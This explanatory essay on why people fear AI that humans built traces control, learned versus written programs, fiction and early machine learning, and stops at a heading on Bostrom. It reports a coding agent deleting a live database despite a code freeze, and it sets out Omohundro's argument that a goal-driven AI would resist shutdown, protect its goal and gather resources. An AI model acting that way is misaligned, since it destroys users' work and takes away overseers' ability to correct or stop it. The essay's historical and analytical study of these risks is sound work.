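# Why People Fear AI That Humans Built

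## Why it seems odd to fear a machine people made

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do work people would otherwise do by thinking, such as playing chess, translating a letter or holding a conversation. Bender (2026) complains in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and a chess program and a chatbot may indeed work in almost entirely different ways. Most of today's fear is about one branch of the field, the systems that companies train on very large amounts of data. The best known are language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn to predict text and are then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

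People worry about AI for many reasons, including jobs, fraud and surveillance. The fear that seems odd is that an AI system might act against the people who made it. The worst case is usually called loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Based on research published before December 2025, the experts judged that AI systems could not yet cause this, but were improving in relevant ways, such as working on their own.

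Both the general public and some of the people who build AI fear it, possibly for different reasons. In a September 2026 Politico poll, nearly two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity (Marcus, 2026, *Sam Altman says trust me*). The builders are divided. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) mentions a research lead at the AI company Anthropic who puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, calls such talk irresponsible and told CBS News there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 (Hong, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*).

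Ignorance could explain much of the public's fear. People who have never seen how a language model is made may be relying on films, headlines or a general distrust of large companies. But ignorance doesn't explain well why an engineer who chose the training data would be afraid. Franzen has a different worry, that some people will use AI to oppress and kill others. That fear isn't puzzling, since people fear weapons in the same way.

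### The argument that there is nothing to fear

The oddness is easier to examine as an explicit argument:

1. People write AI systems.
2. A program does only what its author wrote.
3. Nobody need fear a thing that does only what its makers intended.
4. So nobody need fear AI.

Versions of this argument are common. The investor Marc Andreessen gave a well-known one in June 2023, describing AI as "built by people, owned by people, used by people, controlled by people" (quoted in AIwire, *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen*, 2023). He said the fear that "technology of our own creation" will destroy us comes from culture (Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). The Internet Governance Project states the premise about programs almost word for word: "software is the instruction set that humans give to machines". Huang was blunter in an April 2026 talk, saying that AI is software running on computers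 and "not an alien" (transcribed in Shimabukuro, 2026).

The belief behind the argument is older than computers. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) lists three things that people in the West had long taken for granted: that they know best what they themselves have made, that they firmly control it, and that tools are neutral, so any harm comes from the user. He traces the first belief to Aristotle, who thought craftsmen wiser than people with only experience because craftsmen know why something works. Winner calls these beliefs "conspicuously reasonable" but doubts that any of them held for the technology of the 1970s. In his account, specialists understood little beyond their own small segment, and weapons systems and power networks seemed to grow by their own momentum. He was not writing about learned systems, so the argument was already open to doubt before they arrived.

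People can write a machine's rules and still be surprised by what it does, which weakens the argument that it is odd to fear a machine people made. Suppose a programmer writes a rule that sends any email containing "free" to the junk folder. When a colleague writes to ask whether you are free on Thursday, the filter follows the rule and junks the message, which the programmer did not intend. Now suppose the rule blocks any sender who sends more than a hundred messages in an hour, and the programmer means exactly that. When a school emails four hundred parents to say it is closed because of snow, the filter blocks the school, because the programmer did not foresee that case.

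A program can do only what its author wrote and still do something the author neither meant nor foresaw. According to a World Economic Forum article (2015), the real danger of AI comes from mistakes in the code and situations nobody had thought through, and any human-made object carries the same risks. That last point is fair but not reassuring, because the argument against fearing programs assumes they do what people intended, when all we know is that they do what people wrote.

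The premise about intention fails even for tools with no computer in them. A circular saw that works exactly as its makers intended can take off a finger, and a landmine that works as intended kills or maims people. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, a study of who should be responsible for harm that AI causes, cites American cases about a car's defective wooden wheel (1916), an exploding Coca-Cola bottle (1944) and a power saw (1983) to show that the law has long held manufacturers responsible for foreseeable dangers. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes the usual custom, in which the operator is responsible for what a machine does when it works to specification, and the manufacturer is sometimes responsible when it does not. The custom covers machines in good working order because they can cause harm too.

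### Foresight, understanding and correction

Refuting the argument does not show that AI is worth fearing. Cars and saws are dangerous, but few people dread them. People rely on somebody being in control of a car. Control comes in three kinds: foresight (being able to predict what a thing will do), understanding (knowing how it does it), and correction (being able to stop or change it).

The makers of a toaster understand it, can predict what it will do, and can control it, which may be why these three abilities are easy to mistake for one. But people can have some of them without the others. Someone who makes a die understands it completely but cannot predict a single roll. An anaesthetist can predict that the patient will go under and can turn off the gas, but Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, lists anaesthesia with dark matter among the things people understand less well than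 a toaster oven. Someone who fires a rifle knows how it works and where the bullet is going, but cannot call the bullet back.

Correction probably matters most for fear. People tolerate a lot of surprise and ignorance, in medicine for instance, as long as somebody can stop the treatment before it does much damage. According to each of the main explanations for fearing AI, the makers lack at least one of the three kinds of control. One argument is that a machine with a goal would have reasons to resist correction by its makers. The makers' understanding is also limited, because nobody can yet read the full workings of a large trained model. And they fail to foresee some behavior, as when a system follows its instructions literally but misses their purpose, or turns out to have abilities that nobody planned.

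### The same spam filter, written and learned

Most of these explanations depend on the difference between writing a program and training a system. For example, programmers can build a spam filter either way.

A written program is software whose behaviour follows from rules that a person typed in. For example, a programmer might write a spam filter that moves a message to junk if it contains "lottery" and the sender is not in the address book, or if it contains more than five exclamation marks. The programmer can tell which rule caught any given message and can delete a rule that catches the wrong ones. The filter will miss any trick the programmer did not think of.

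To train the filter, the programmer collects, say, ten thousand old messages that people have marked as junk or wanted. Each word in them gets a number. The filter adds up the numbers for the words in a message and moves it to junk if the total is above zero. At first the numbers are arbitrary, so the filter is useless. A training procedure then goes through the old messages and, after each mistake, shifts the numbers a little to make that mistake less likely. By the end, "lottery" might be at 2.1, "results" at 0.2, "Thursday" at −0.8 and "regards" at 0.3. "Lottery results Thursday, regards" would then score 1.8 and go to junk.

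The filter gives the word "regards" a weight of 0.3, which counts slightly against a message. The only explanation for that number is that training on the ten thousand messages produced it, since nobody entered it by hand. The filter is a learned system, which means its behaviour follows from numbers set by training, called parameters. The quantity that training raises or lowers, here the number of mistakes, is called the objective.

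*ai is not software* usefully distinguishes the training code, which is ordinary software, from its output, which is a large set of numbers. The programmer of the learned filter did write the instruction "add up the numbers". Hilbert describes the change as an inversion. Traditionally, people gave the computer data and a recipe, and it produced an answer. In machine learning, people give it data and a goal, and it produces the recipe.

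A filter this small is easy to understand. Anyone can read down the list of words and set the parameter for "regards" to zero. Training alone therefore does not prevent people from understanding or correcting what they make. Looking at how a parameter gets its value helps show what does.

### One step of training

Take a system with a single parameter, w, that predicts by multiplying its input, x, by w. Let w start at 0.5. The training example has an input of 2, and the right answer, or target, is 3.

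prediction = w × x = 0.5 × 2 = 1

squared error = (1 − 3)² = 4

The training procedure now uses the gradient, which measures how fast the error changes as w changes, to determine which way to move w.

gradient = 2 × (prediction − target) × x = 2 × (−2) × 2 = −8

The minus sign means raising w will lower the error. To avoid overshooting, we multiply the gradient by a small step size, here 0.1, and subtract the result from w.

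new w = 0.5 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.3

The prediction is now 1.3 × 2 = 2.6 and the squared error is 0.16. A second step takes w to 1.46 and the error to 0.0064, and further steps bring w closer to 1.5, where the prediction is exactly right.

People chose almost everything in this example, including the form of the system, the squared error, the step size, the training example and the rule for changing w, but nobody chose the value 1.3. With only one parameter and one example, anybody could have foreseen that value, because it follows from those choices by school arithmetic.

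It soon stops being practical. Suppose there is a second example, with an input of 1 and a target of 2. Fitting the first example exactly would take a w of 1.5, and fitting the second would take a w of 2. The value with the smallest total squared error is 1.6, which gets both slightly wrong. The parameter is a compromise and no longer stands for anything in particular. A small error on these two examples also does not settle how good the prediction will be for an input of 50. Generalisation is how a learned system behaves in situations its training did not contain, and people usually find out by trying it.

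Developers build a language model with this procedure at enormous scale. The model has billions or trillions of parameters, and researchers have no idea how to pick good values in advance, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, so they start from random ones. In the first stage, called pretraining, the model predicts the next word in a snippet of text and a separate algorithm nudges the parameters towards the right answer, trillions of times over. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then train the model further by showing it examples of good answers. They also let it try things and give it a reward, a score that is high when people prefer the answer or when a program can check that it is correct. Finally, they can turn the model into an agent by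 connecting it to a web browser, a memory and a computer on which it can run commands, and setting it a task of many steps to carry out with little supervision.

Giving an agent an instruction is different from writing a rule into a program. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a public trial in which a coding agent deleted a live database despite a code freeze, a ban on changes. A conventional program can enforce a freeze with a line of code that blocks every change. The agent received the freeze as text, which its training made it likely, but not certain, to follow. The vendor responded with conventional software safeguards. It had its platform separate live data from test data automatically, made changes easier to undo, and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

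### "Grown, not built", and what developers still decide

People who work on these systems often say that they grow them. The language model researcher Martin Wattenberg told Quanta Magazine that anyone can raise a tomato plant from seed with some water and weeding, "but how on earth does that tomato plant work?" In an interview for *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, contrasts designing the specific behaviours of traditional software with "sort of growing" a model. *AI is a technology like wheat and horses* (Ruby, 2026) makes the same distinction. An engineer could explain why every part of a car is there, whereas people shaped wheat and horses to their needs without putting them together. A column in Communications of the ACM (2022) had already argued that it was hard to keep calling large learned systems "designed",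 because civil engineers don't have the happy surprise of finding that a bridge can do things they never planned.

The tomato comparison rebuts Andreessen and Huang at their weakest point, because people can make something without knowing how it works or what it will do. Trott has used the comparison but has reservations about it. He prefers to say directly that engineers know what they train a model to do and how they train it, but do not always know why it ends up doing other things or how it does them.

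Taken literally, though, "grown" leaves out much of the control AI developers have. Unlike a gardener growing a tomato, they choose the objective of what they make. They also choose which text to collect and what to filter out of it, the architecture (how the calculations that use the parameters are arranged), which answers earn a reward, which tests a model must pass, which tools it may use, and whether and to whom to release it. They can read every parameter of a finished model and change any of them, which is far more access than a gardener has to a plant.

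Some harm can be traced directly to one of these decisions. Hilbert gives the example of an American health-risk algorithm whose designers used patients' past healthcare costs to estimate their need, which skewed access to extra care against Black patients. Calling that system "grown" would excuse the people who chose that measure. For this reason, Salvaggio (2026) objects in *The System From Nowhere* to describing AI as a force that emerged spontaneously.

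Hilbert offers a better comparison, between a language model and a die with astronomically many sides. The maker of a fair die chooses the odds but not any particular roll, and a language model's odds likewise depend on its developer's choices. The comparison is imperfect because the maker of a six-sided die knows the odds, while the developer of a language model has to estimate them by testing, and the tests cover almost none of what could happen. Hilbert estimates that there are about 10^640,000 possible full-length prompts to GPT-4, a model no longer in use.

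The developers' decisions matter for both blame and control, which are easy to confuse. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in which, as control over a learning system passes from its designer to its training, it becomes less fair to hold a person responsible for what the system does. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) replies that control persists because somebody chose to switch the system on, as a commander chooses whether to launch an autonomous weapon. That choice may well be enough for blame, but it does not make the system safe, since people also choose to light fires that they cannot put out. Hilbert, who thinks the chain of human decisions never breaks, compares the developer to a parent giving a fifteen-year-old a driving lesson. The parent is liable for the driving but cannot fully control it, even from the passenger seat, so it would not be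 odd for the parent to feel afraid.

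## 1818 to 1960: rebellious creations in fiction and the first learning programs

Long before anyone could build a machine that learned, writers imagined human creations turning on their makers. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, linked unease about computers to two older examples, Frankenstein's monster and the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy who enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of the ways AI could harm whole societies, credits fiction with recognising the risk first, and names the writers Samuel Butler and Karel Čapek ahead of any scientist. Stories can't show what machines will do, and it takes surveys to find out whether stories cause the public's fear. The early stories differ on what goes wrong, and engineers later disagreed about some of the same points.

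### What goes wrong in the stories

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the student Victor Frankenstein assembles a huge, humanlike creature from corpse parts and brings it to life. He finds it hideous and runs away. The creature starts out gentle and learns to speak and read by secretly watching a family in their cottage. It turns to murder after the people it approaches drive it away, and murders again after Frankenstein destroys the companion he had promised it. Frankenstein did not foresee any of this, but his worse failure was abandoning the creature on its first night, when he had his best chance of correcting it.

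Samuel Butler described a danger for which no single maker was to blame, because people designed individual machines but nobody planned how machines as a whole would develop. In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, he sent a New Zealand newspaper a letter headed "Darwin among the Machines". He argued that machines were evolving as animals had, only much faster, because people kept the better engines and scrapped the rest. He expected people eventually to be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and he called, perhaps not quite seriously, for the destruction of every machine. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), a country has already destroyed its advanced machines. One of its scholars answers the objection that machines can't reproduce without human help by pointing out that red clover can't reproduce without bees.

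Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. Its robots are artificial people of flesh and blood, which a factory makes as cheap workers. The managers want workers without feelings, but a woman who pities the robots asks one of the factory's scientists to make them more human. He secretly alters some of them, and they come to resent their masters. By then people have handed nearly all work to robots, and governments have armed them as soldiers. The robots kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands.

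The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov thought writers were using this plot out of habit. He called the fear of mechanical men the "Frankenstein complex", and in his stories it's a nuisance for robot manufacturers, who do all they can to reassure the public, mainly by building three laws into every robot. The first forbids a robot to harm a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The second requires it to obey people unless that would break the first law. The third requires it to protect itself unless that would break either of the others.

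Many of the stories are about the laws going wrong. In "Runaround" (1942), two engineers on Mercury casually tell a robot to fetch some selenium. Because the robot was expensive, its makers have given it an unusually strong third law, which tells it to protect itself. There is danger near the selenium, so the robot runs in circles at the distance where the weak order and the strong self-protection cancel out. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), the managers of a space base have ordered a few robots without the first law's clause about inaction, because ordinary robots kept dragging staff away from mild radiation. An angry worker tells one of these robots to lose itself, and it hides among 62 others that look the same. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), computers run the world economy. They conclude that people would suffer if anyone removed them, so they obey the first law by quietly damaging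 their opponents' careers.

The robot makers in Asimov's stories get into trouble because they did not work out the consequences of their own rules. Their failures are closer to the spam filter that blocked a school than to Čapek's revolt. But Asimov assumed that a maker could build a rule into a robot so firmly that the robot could not break it. A language model can break an instruction, as the coding agent did when it deleted a live database.

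### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

While novelists imagined machines that rebelled, people who knew real machines tended to say that such machines could only obey. The best-known statement of this view is in the mathematician Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She wanted to keep readers from expecting too much of it. Later generations applied her remark to all computers, and people still repeat it in the claim that a program does only what its author wrote.

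In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) treated Lovelace's remark as one of several objections to the idea that a machine could think. He thought it was fair for the machines she knew. But the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough memory and speed it could imitate any other digital computer, including one that learned. Turing wrote that Lovelace had no reason to think of this and no obligation to claim everything that could be claimed.

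Another version of the objection is that a machine can never surprise us. Turing replied that machines surprised him constantly, because he would do a calculation in a hurry, assume that the voltage in one place was the same as in another, and forget the assumption. This reply is weak by itself, since a more careful person would have been surprised less often. His explanation of why people believe the objection is stronger. He thought philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. But a person can know every rule in a program and have little idea what the program will do.

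In his other reply, Turing suggested writing a simple "child" program and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments, because writing a program to imitate an adult mind would take far too long. A reward would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and a punishment less likely. He had taught such a machine a few things, but he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

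Turing predicted that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the user tries to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing thought this difference made Lovelace's principle seem strange. He had also noticed that engineers might build a machine that works but be unable to describe satisfactorily how it works, because they had developed it largely by experiment. He wrote this when computers were a few years old, and it is a fair description of how companies make language models.

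Turing argued that a machine can change its lesser rules while its deepest rules stay fixed, and he compared this with the Constitution of the United States. He was explaining how a machine could change its own rules, which may seem contradictory because something has to tell it how to make the changes. Similarly, in today's learning systems, the training code stays fixed while the parameters change.

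In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a 1951 talk published only after his death, Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip people. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*.

Turing offered very little argument for this expectation. He gave a reason to think that machines would become more able than people, but that would not necessarily put them in charge. Professors, for example, do not generally rule the countries they live in. He did not explain why a machine would try to take control, or why its makers could not simply turn it off. Most later arguments for fearing AI are attempts to answer these two questions.

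### Why a written program can defy prediction

Turing also gave an example of unpredictability that involved no learning. He had written a small program for the computer at Manchester, using only 1,000 units of storage. When given a sixteen-digit number, it returned another within two seconds. He defied anybody to learn enough from these results to predict the result for a number they had not tried. The example shows how little people can tell about a program from its behaviour alone. But because Turing had written the program, he could have worked out any result by following the instructions with pencil and paper.

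Sometimes a programmer has no quicker way to find out what a program will do than to run it. For example, one program starts with a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. Starting from 26 takes 10 steps, while starting from 27 takes 111 and climbs as high as 9,232. A child can understand the rules completely, but hardly anyone could guess from them that the two results would be so different.

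In 1936 Turing had proved a much more general result about what programmers call the halting problem. No single method can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. To see why, suppose somebody has such a method and has written it as a program called Checker. Someone else could then use Checker to write a program called Contrary, which works as follows:

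1. Contrary takes the text of any program as its input.
2. It uses Checker to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
3. If Checker's answer is "it would stop", Contrary runs for ever. If the answer is "it would run for ever", Contrary stops.

When Contrary is given its own text, it runs for ever if Checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if Checker predicts that it will run for ever. Checker is wrong either way, so nobody can write a Checker that is always right.

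Less contrived programs can cause trouble too. Imagine a program a few lines long that searches the positive whole numbers for a cube that is the sum of two cubes, a fourth power that is the sum of two fourth powers, and so on, and stops if it finds one. In about 1637 Pierre de Fermat wrote that no such numbers exist. If he was right, the program would never stop, but mathematicians could not be sure of that until Andrew Wiles completed a proof in 1994.

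The proof rules out a method that works for every program, but engineers can still prove a great deal about particular programs, especially if they keep them simple. A real computer also has limited memory, so in theory somebody could trace it through every possible state. In practice there are far too many, since Turing put the number for the Manchester machine at about 10^50,000. More importantly, the halting problem limits people's ability to predict what a program will do, but not their ability to correct it, because they can unplug the computer without knowing whether Contrary would ever stop.

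Ordinary software is hard to predict mostly because its behaviour depends on what it encounters. An article in Creative Computing (1977), a collection for computer hobbyists, discusses programs that respond to clues in their surroundings and diagnose their own failures. It rejects the conclusion that the programmer can accurately predict what such a program will do.

### Samuel's checkers program

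By then, such a program had existed for two decades. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had spent years of his spare time teaching a computer to play checkers. In 1955 he finished the first version that learned, and he showed it on television in February 1956. His journal paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959), reported that a computer could learn to play a better game than the person who wrote its program after 8 or 10 hours of playing time.

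The program chose its moves by looking ahead at its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those replies, and so on. It usually looked at least three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and went as far as twenty when there were pieces to capture. It could not look ahead to the end of the game. Samuel estimated that exploring every possible path would mean considering about 10^40 choices of move, which would take even an impossibly fast computer 10^21 centuries.

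So the program had to evaluate unfinished positions, which it did with a scoring formula. The formula measured several features of the board, such as how many more pieces one side had or how much more freely its pieces could move, multiplied each by a weight, and added up the results. The program then worked backwards from the scored positions, assuming the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the program, and made the move that left it best off.

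Here is an example with invented numbers and only two features. Suppose move A leads to a position with a piece score of 1 and a mobility score of −2, so the program is one piece ahead but short of good moves. Move B leads to a piece score of 0 and a mobility score of 3. The weights start at 6 for pieces and 1 for mobility.

move A = 6 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 4

move B = 6 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 3

The program plays A. After more games, learning has raised the weight for mobility to 2.

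move A = 6 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = 2

move B = 6 × 0 + 2 × 3 = 6

The program now plays B, giving up the extra piece for freedom of movement. Only one weight has changed, while the rules of checkers and the code that multiplies and adds are the same as before.

The program had no teacher to tell it which moves were good, so Samuel had it learn from its own look-ahead. A score based on several future moves is usually more reliable than one based only on the current board. The program therefore saved its score for the current position and, at its next turn, compared it with the score it got by looking ahead from the new position. If the saved score was 3 and the later one was 7, the earlier position was probably better than the formula had indicated, so the features that had counted in its favour deserved more weight. The program kept a running record of how well each feature had agreed with these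 corrections and set the weights from that record. Samuel allowed only powers of two as weights, so a feature's weight might go from 1 to 2 to 4 as it proved more reliable.

The program got much of its practice by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its formula after every move, while Beta kept the same formula for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's formula. If Alpha lost too often, usually three times, Samuel had the program set the most important weight in Alpha's formula to zero, on the assumption that Alpha was on the wrong track. The program also chose which features to use. The formula used 16 at a time, with 22 in reserve, and the program kept replacing the ones that seemed to matter least. Samuel had supplied the whole list, but he had found some of the features more or less by accident, and those had little to do with how experts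 think about checkers.

Samuel fixed the piece advantage himself and did not let the program change it, because it was "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task". If he had reversed its sign, the program would have learned to get better and better at losing its pieces. He described another danger in a footnote. A program that only has to make its early scores agree with its later ones could do so by counting the squares on the board, a number that never changes. Fixing the piece advantage also prevented this. The footnote is an early example of the trouble with stated objectives, which became a large subject after 2016.

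The program learned erratically during its first 28 games of self-play. At least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed. Fairly good amateurs who played the program after about 20 games called it "tricky but beatable". By the end it seemed close to better-than-average play, although it still had not learned to win with two kings against one in a double corner. Samuel's sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reported that a greatly improved version still could not outplay masters.

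Samuel lost some of his ability to predict the program. After it had learned for a few hours, he could not have said what it would play without repeating its calculations. He still understood it fairly well, because it regularly printed its leading features and their records. A person could read the list in a minute, though it might be hard to say why a given feature had risen to the top. He kept his full ability to correct the program. When the learning got stuck, he could return the program to an earlier state by hand, and after the first tests he rewrote the parts that had made it erratic.

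### The 1960 dispute between Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drew a darker conclusion from the same program. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He thought people had unknowingly inferred from this that they could step in and change what a machine was doing at any time. They had dismissed Butler's warnings on that basis.

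Wiener based part of his case on machines that learn. He wrote that checkers machines could clearly beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, so they "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their maker. People who had played against the machines found their tactics original, and even the weights in their strategy were not what anyone had expected.

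The rest of Wiener's case was about speed, and it would apply even to a machine that never learned anything. He allowed that people can perhaps eventually understand any machine they build, but they may understand it only after it has finished, too late to prevent harm. He compared this to a driver who reacts so slowly that the car hits a wall before he can stop it.

An off switch would not solve the problem, because somebody has to know when to use it. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the patient's muscles work but he can't feel the position of his limbs, so he falls over. He also described a bottle factory that a machine runs for maximum output. The owner could go bankrupt from the stock of unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener wanted people to be very sure of the purpose they gave such a machine, since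 they might not get the chance to change it.

He also compared machines with slaves. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but he thought nobody can be completely both. Clever Greek slaves, he argued, must often have dominated their duller Roman masters. This is essentially the plot of *R.U.R.*, and I think it is the weakest part of the article.

People have wants of their own before anyone enslaves them, but Wiener gave no reason why a machine that plays checkers well would have any.

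Samuel replied in the same journal that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Apart from the occasional malfunction, he said, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer specified. He argued that anyone who disagreed must believe in magic or think the human will is an illusion.

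Samuel never changed his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence: A Frontier of Automation*, Samuel (1962) called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Commenting on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener later had an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. He also pointed out that Wiener had been calm in 1952, when he thought that machines threatened people only by embodying "our own stupidities and shortcomings".

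Samuel was right that his program had no will. It did not want to win, and he had decided what counted as winning. He was also right that Wiener exaggerated when he wrote of machines escaping control. Samuel's program could beat him at checkers, but it could only play checkers, at about 30 seconds a move, and he could switch it off whenever he liked.

But the claim about what people "put in" is ambiguous. Samuel put in the rule for adjusting the weights but not the weights themselves, and his paper describes their correct values as "unknown and unspecified" at the start. If "put in" covers everything that follows from what the programmer typed, the claim is true but not reassuring, because the programmer may not know what follows. If it covers only what the programmer knew about, Samuel's own program is a counterexample. His exception for malfunctions is also too narrow. In his second series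 of tests, the computer worked properly, but a programming error he had put in unintentionally disabled the procedure by which Beta took over Alpha's formula.

Wiener's argument about speed also still holds after the reply, because it does not depend on the machine having a will, and the bottle factory has none. In August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital started using faulty software that sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market, and the firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The software was a written program and the staff were free to turn it off, but they took most of that time to work out what was wrong.

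The two men may have disagreed less than they seemed to. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener called the danger of computers getting the upper hand "essentially intellectual laziness", by which he meant people's failure to learn what machines can and cannot do. Samuel also thought the failings were human. They did disagree about whether careful people would always notice a mistake in time to correct it. A checkers program could not settle that question, because losing a game does no harm.

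### Matthias's responsibility gap

If a machine's intentions are always its programmer's, as Samuel held, then the programmer is responsible for what the machine does. Matthias thought that learning machines break this connection.

Matthias starts from the common view that we can fairly hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew enough about what would happen and had enough control to prevent it. A programmer who writes a program's rules roughly meets both conditions, since she chose the rules and could have checked them. The maker of a learned system chose only how it would learn. If the system goes on learning after the sale, the maker has not even seen the version that does the harm. The user usually knows less still. So nobody will meet both conditions for some harms, and Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody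 can justly be blamed.

Suppose a company sells a spam filter that keeps learning from what each customer deletes. After a year, one customer's filter junks a letter from a hospital, and he misses an operation. The company never saw the weights that caused this, and the customer didn't know the filter had weights. But Samuel's program shows that the gap in responsibility need not cover everything a learning program does. By Matthias's test, Samuel would not be responsible for a particular bad move that came from learned weights, but he would be responsible if the program gave away all its pieces, because he himself fixed whether having more pieces counted for or against it.

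The usual reply is that makers can be responsible for a particular harm without foreseeing it, because they know they can't predict the system and choose to release it anyway. Someone who keeps a tiger doesn't know whom it will attack, but many legal systems make him pay for the damage however careful he was.

This reply works well for compensation but is less convincing about blame. Making a company pay doesn't show that it did wrong, and a company might test a filter very carefully and still miss the hospital letter. The tiger's keeper also builds a cage because he knows roughly what kind of harm to expect, which the maker of a system that learns to do many different things may not know.

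## 1965 to 2014: why a machine with a goal might resist its makers

Turing predicted that machines would take control but did not explain why. Later writers reasoned that a machine might resist its makers only because resisting helps it finish the job they gave it, even if it hates no one and feels nothing.

### Good's condition

Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, published the first part of the argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough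 to tell us how to keep it under control" (reprinted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*).

Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, as Gizmodo points out, so he was not trying to frighten anyone. Gizmodo also notes that people who quote the passage often omit the condition about docility. organism.earth's collection *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* omits it, but includes his forecast that someone would more likely than not build the machine within the twentieth century.

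How explosive the process would be depends on how hard each improvement is. If each machine can design a successor 10% more capable than itself, then after 50 rounds the latest machine is about 117 times as capable as the original. But if improvements get harder to find, so that the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no machine in the series will be more than about 21% more capable than the original. We can't tell from Good's definition which of these cases is closer to the truth.

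A fast explosion would make the slow human reactions that worried Wiener a much bigger problem, since the makers would have to get the machine's purpose right before it outpaced them. Speed alone would not explain why the machine might not be docile. In a 1993 essay, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. Vinge thought such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. But rabbits did not design humans or choose what humans care about, so the comparison assumes, without showing, that people could not keep a machine they designed as their tool.

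### Omohundro's chess robot

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that a system with a harmless goal could still behave harmfully, because almost any goal gives a sufficiently capable system the same few reasons for action. He called these reasons drives, and defined them as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

In a March 2008 talk, which he posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he used the example of a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. He described what it would do if it were powerful enough and always took the actions most likely to achieve its goal.

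A chess-playing robot would improve its own software, because a better algorithm helps in every later game. Before changing itself, it would make sure that its goal survived the change. Omohundro imagined a book-loving system that picks up the goal of burning books. Burning books would serve its original goal worse than doing nothing, so the system has reason to protect that goal from change. The chess robot would also prevent people from turning it off, because it can't play chess when it is off. It would gather computing power, energy and materials, because more of these allow better chess. Its goal includes no concern for anyone it hurts in getting them, and Omohundro said it would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

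Omohundro also thought such systems would become consistent maximisers, because a system that could rewrite itself would find and remove its own inconsistencies. Inconsistent preferences can lead to waste. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will keep buying tickets and never end up better off. According to a theorem in economics, roughly stated, an agent avoids this kind of waste only if it acts as though it gives every outcome a score, multiplies each score by the outcome's probability, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest sum. Economists call this sum the action's expected utility.

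That step is open to doubt. Someone with circular preferences loses money only if she keeps meeting people who exploit them, and looking for all her own inconsistencies also takes effort. *AI prediction case study 5* finds strong evidence for the weaker claim in Omohundro's paper, that an AI design could end up with these drives. The stronger claim, that AI systems very likely would have them, needs more assumptions.

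### Bostrom's two theses

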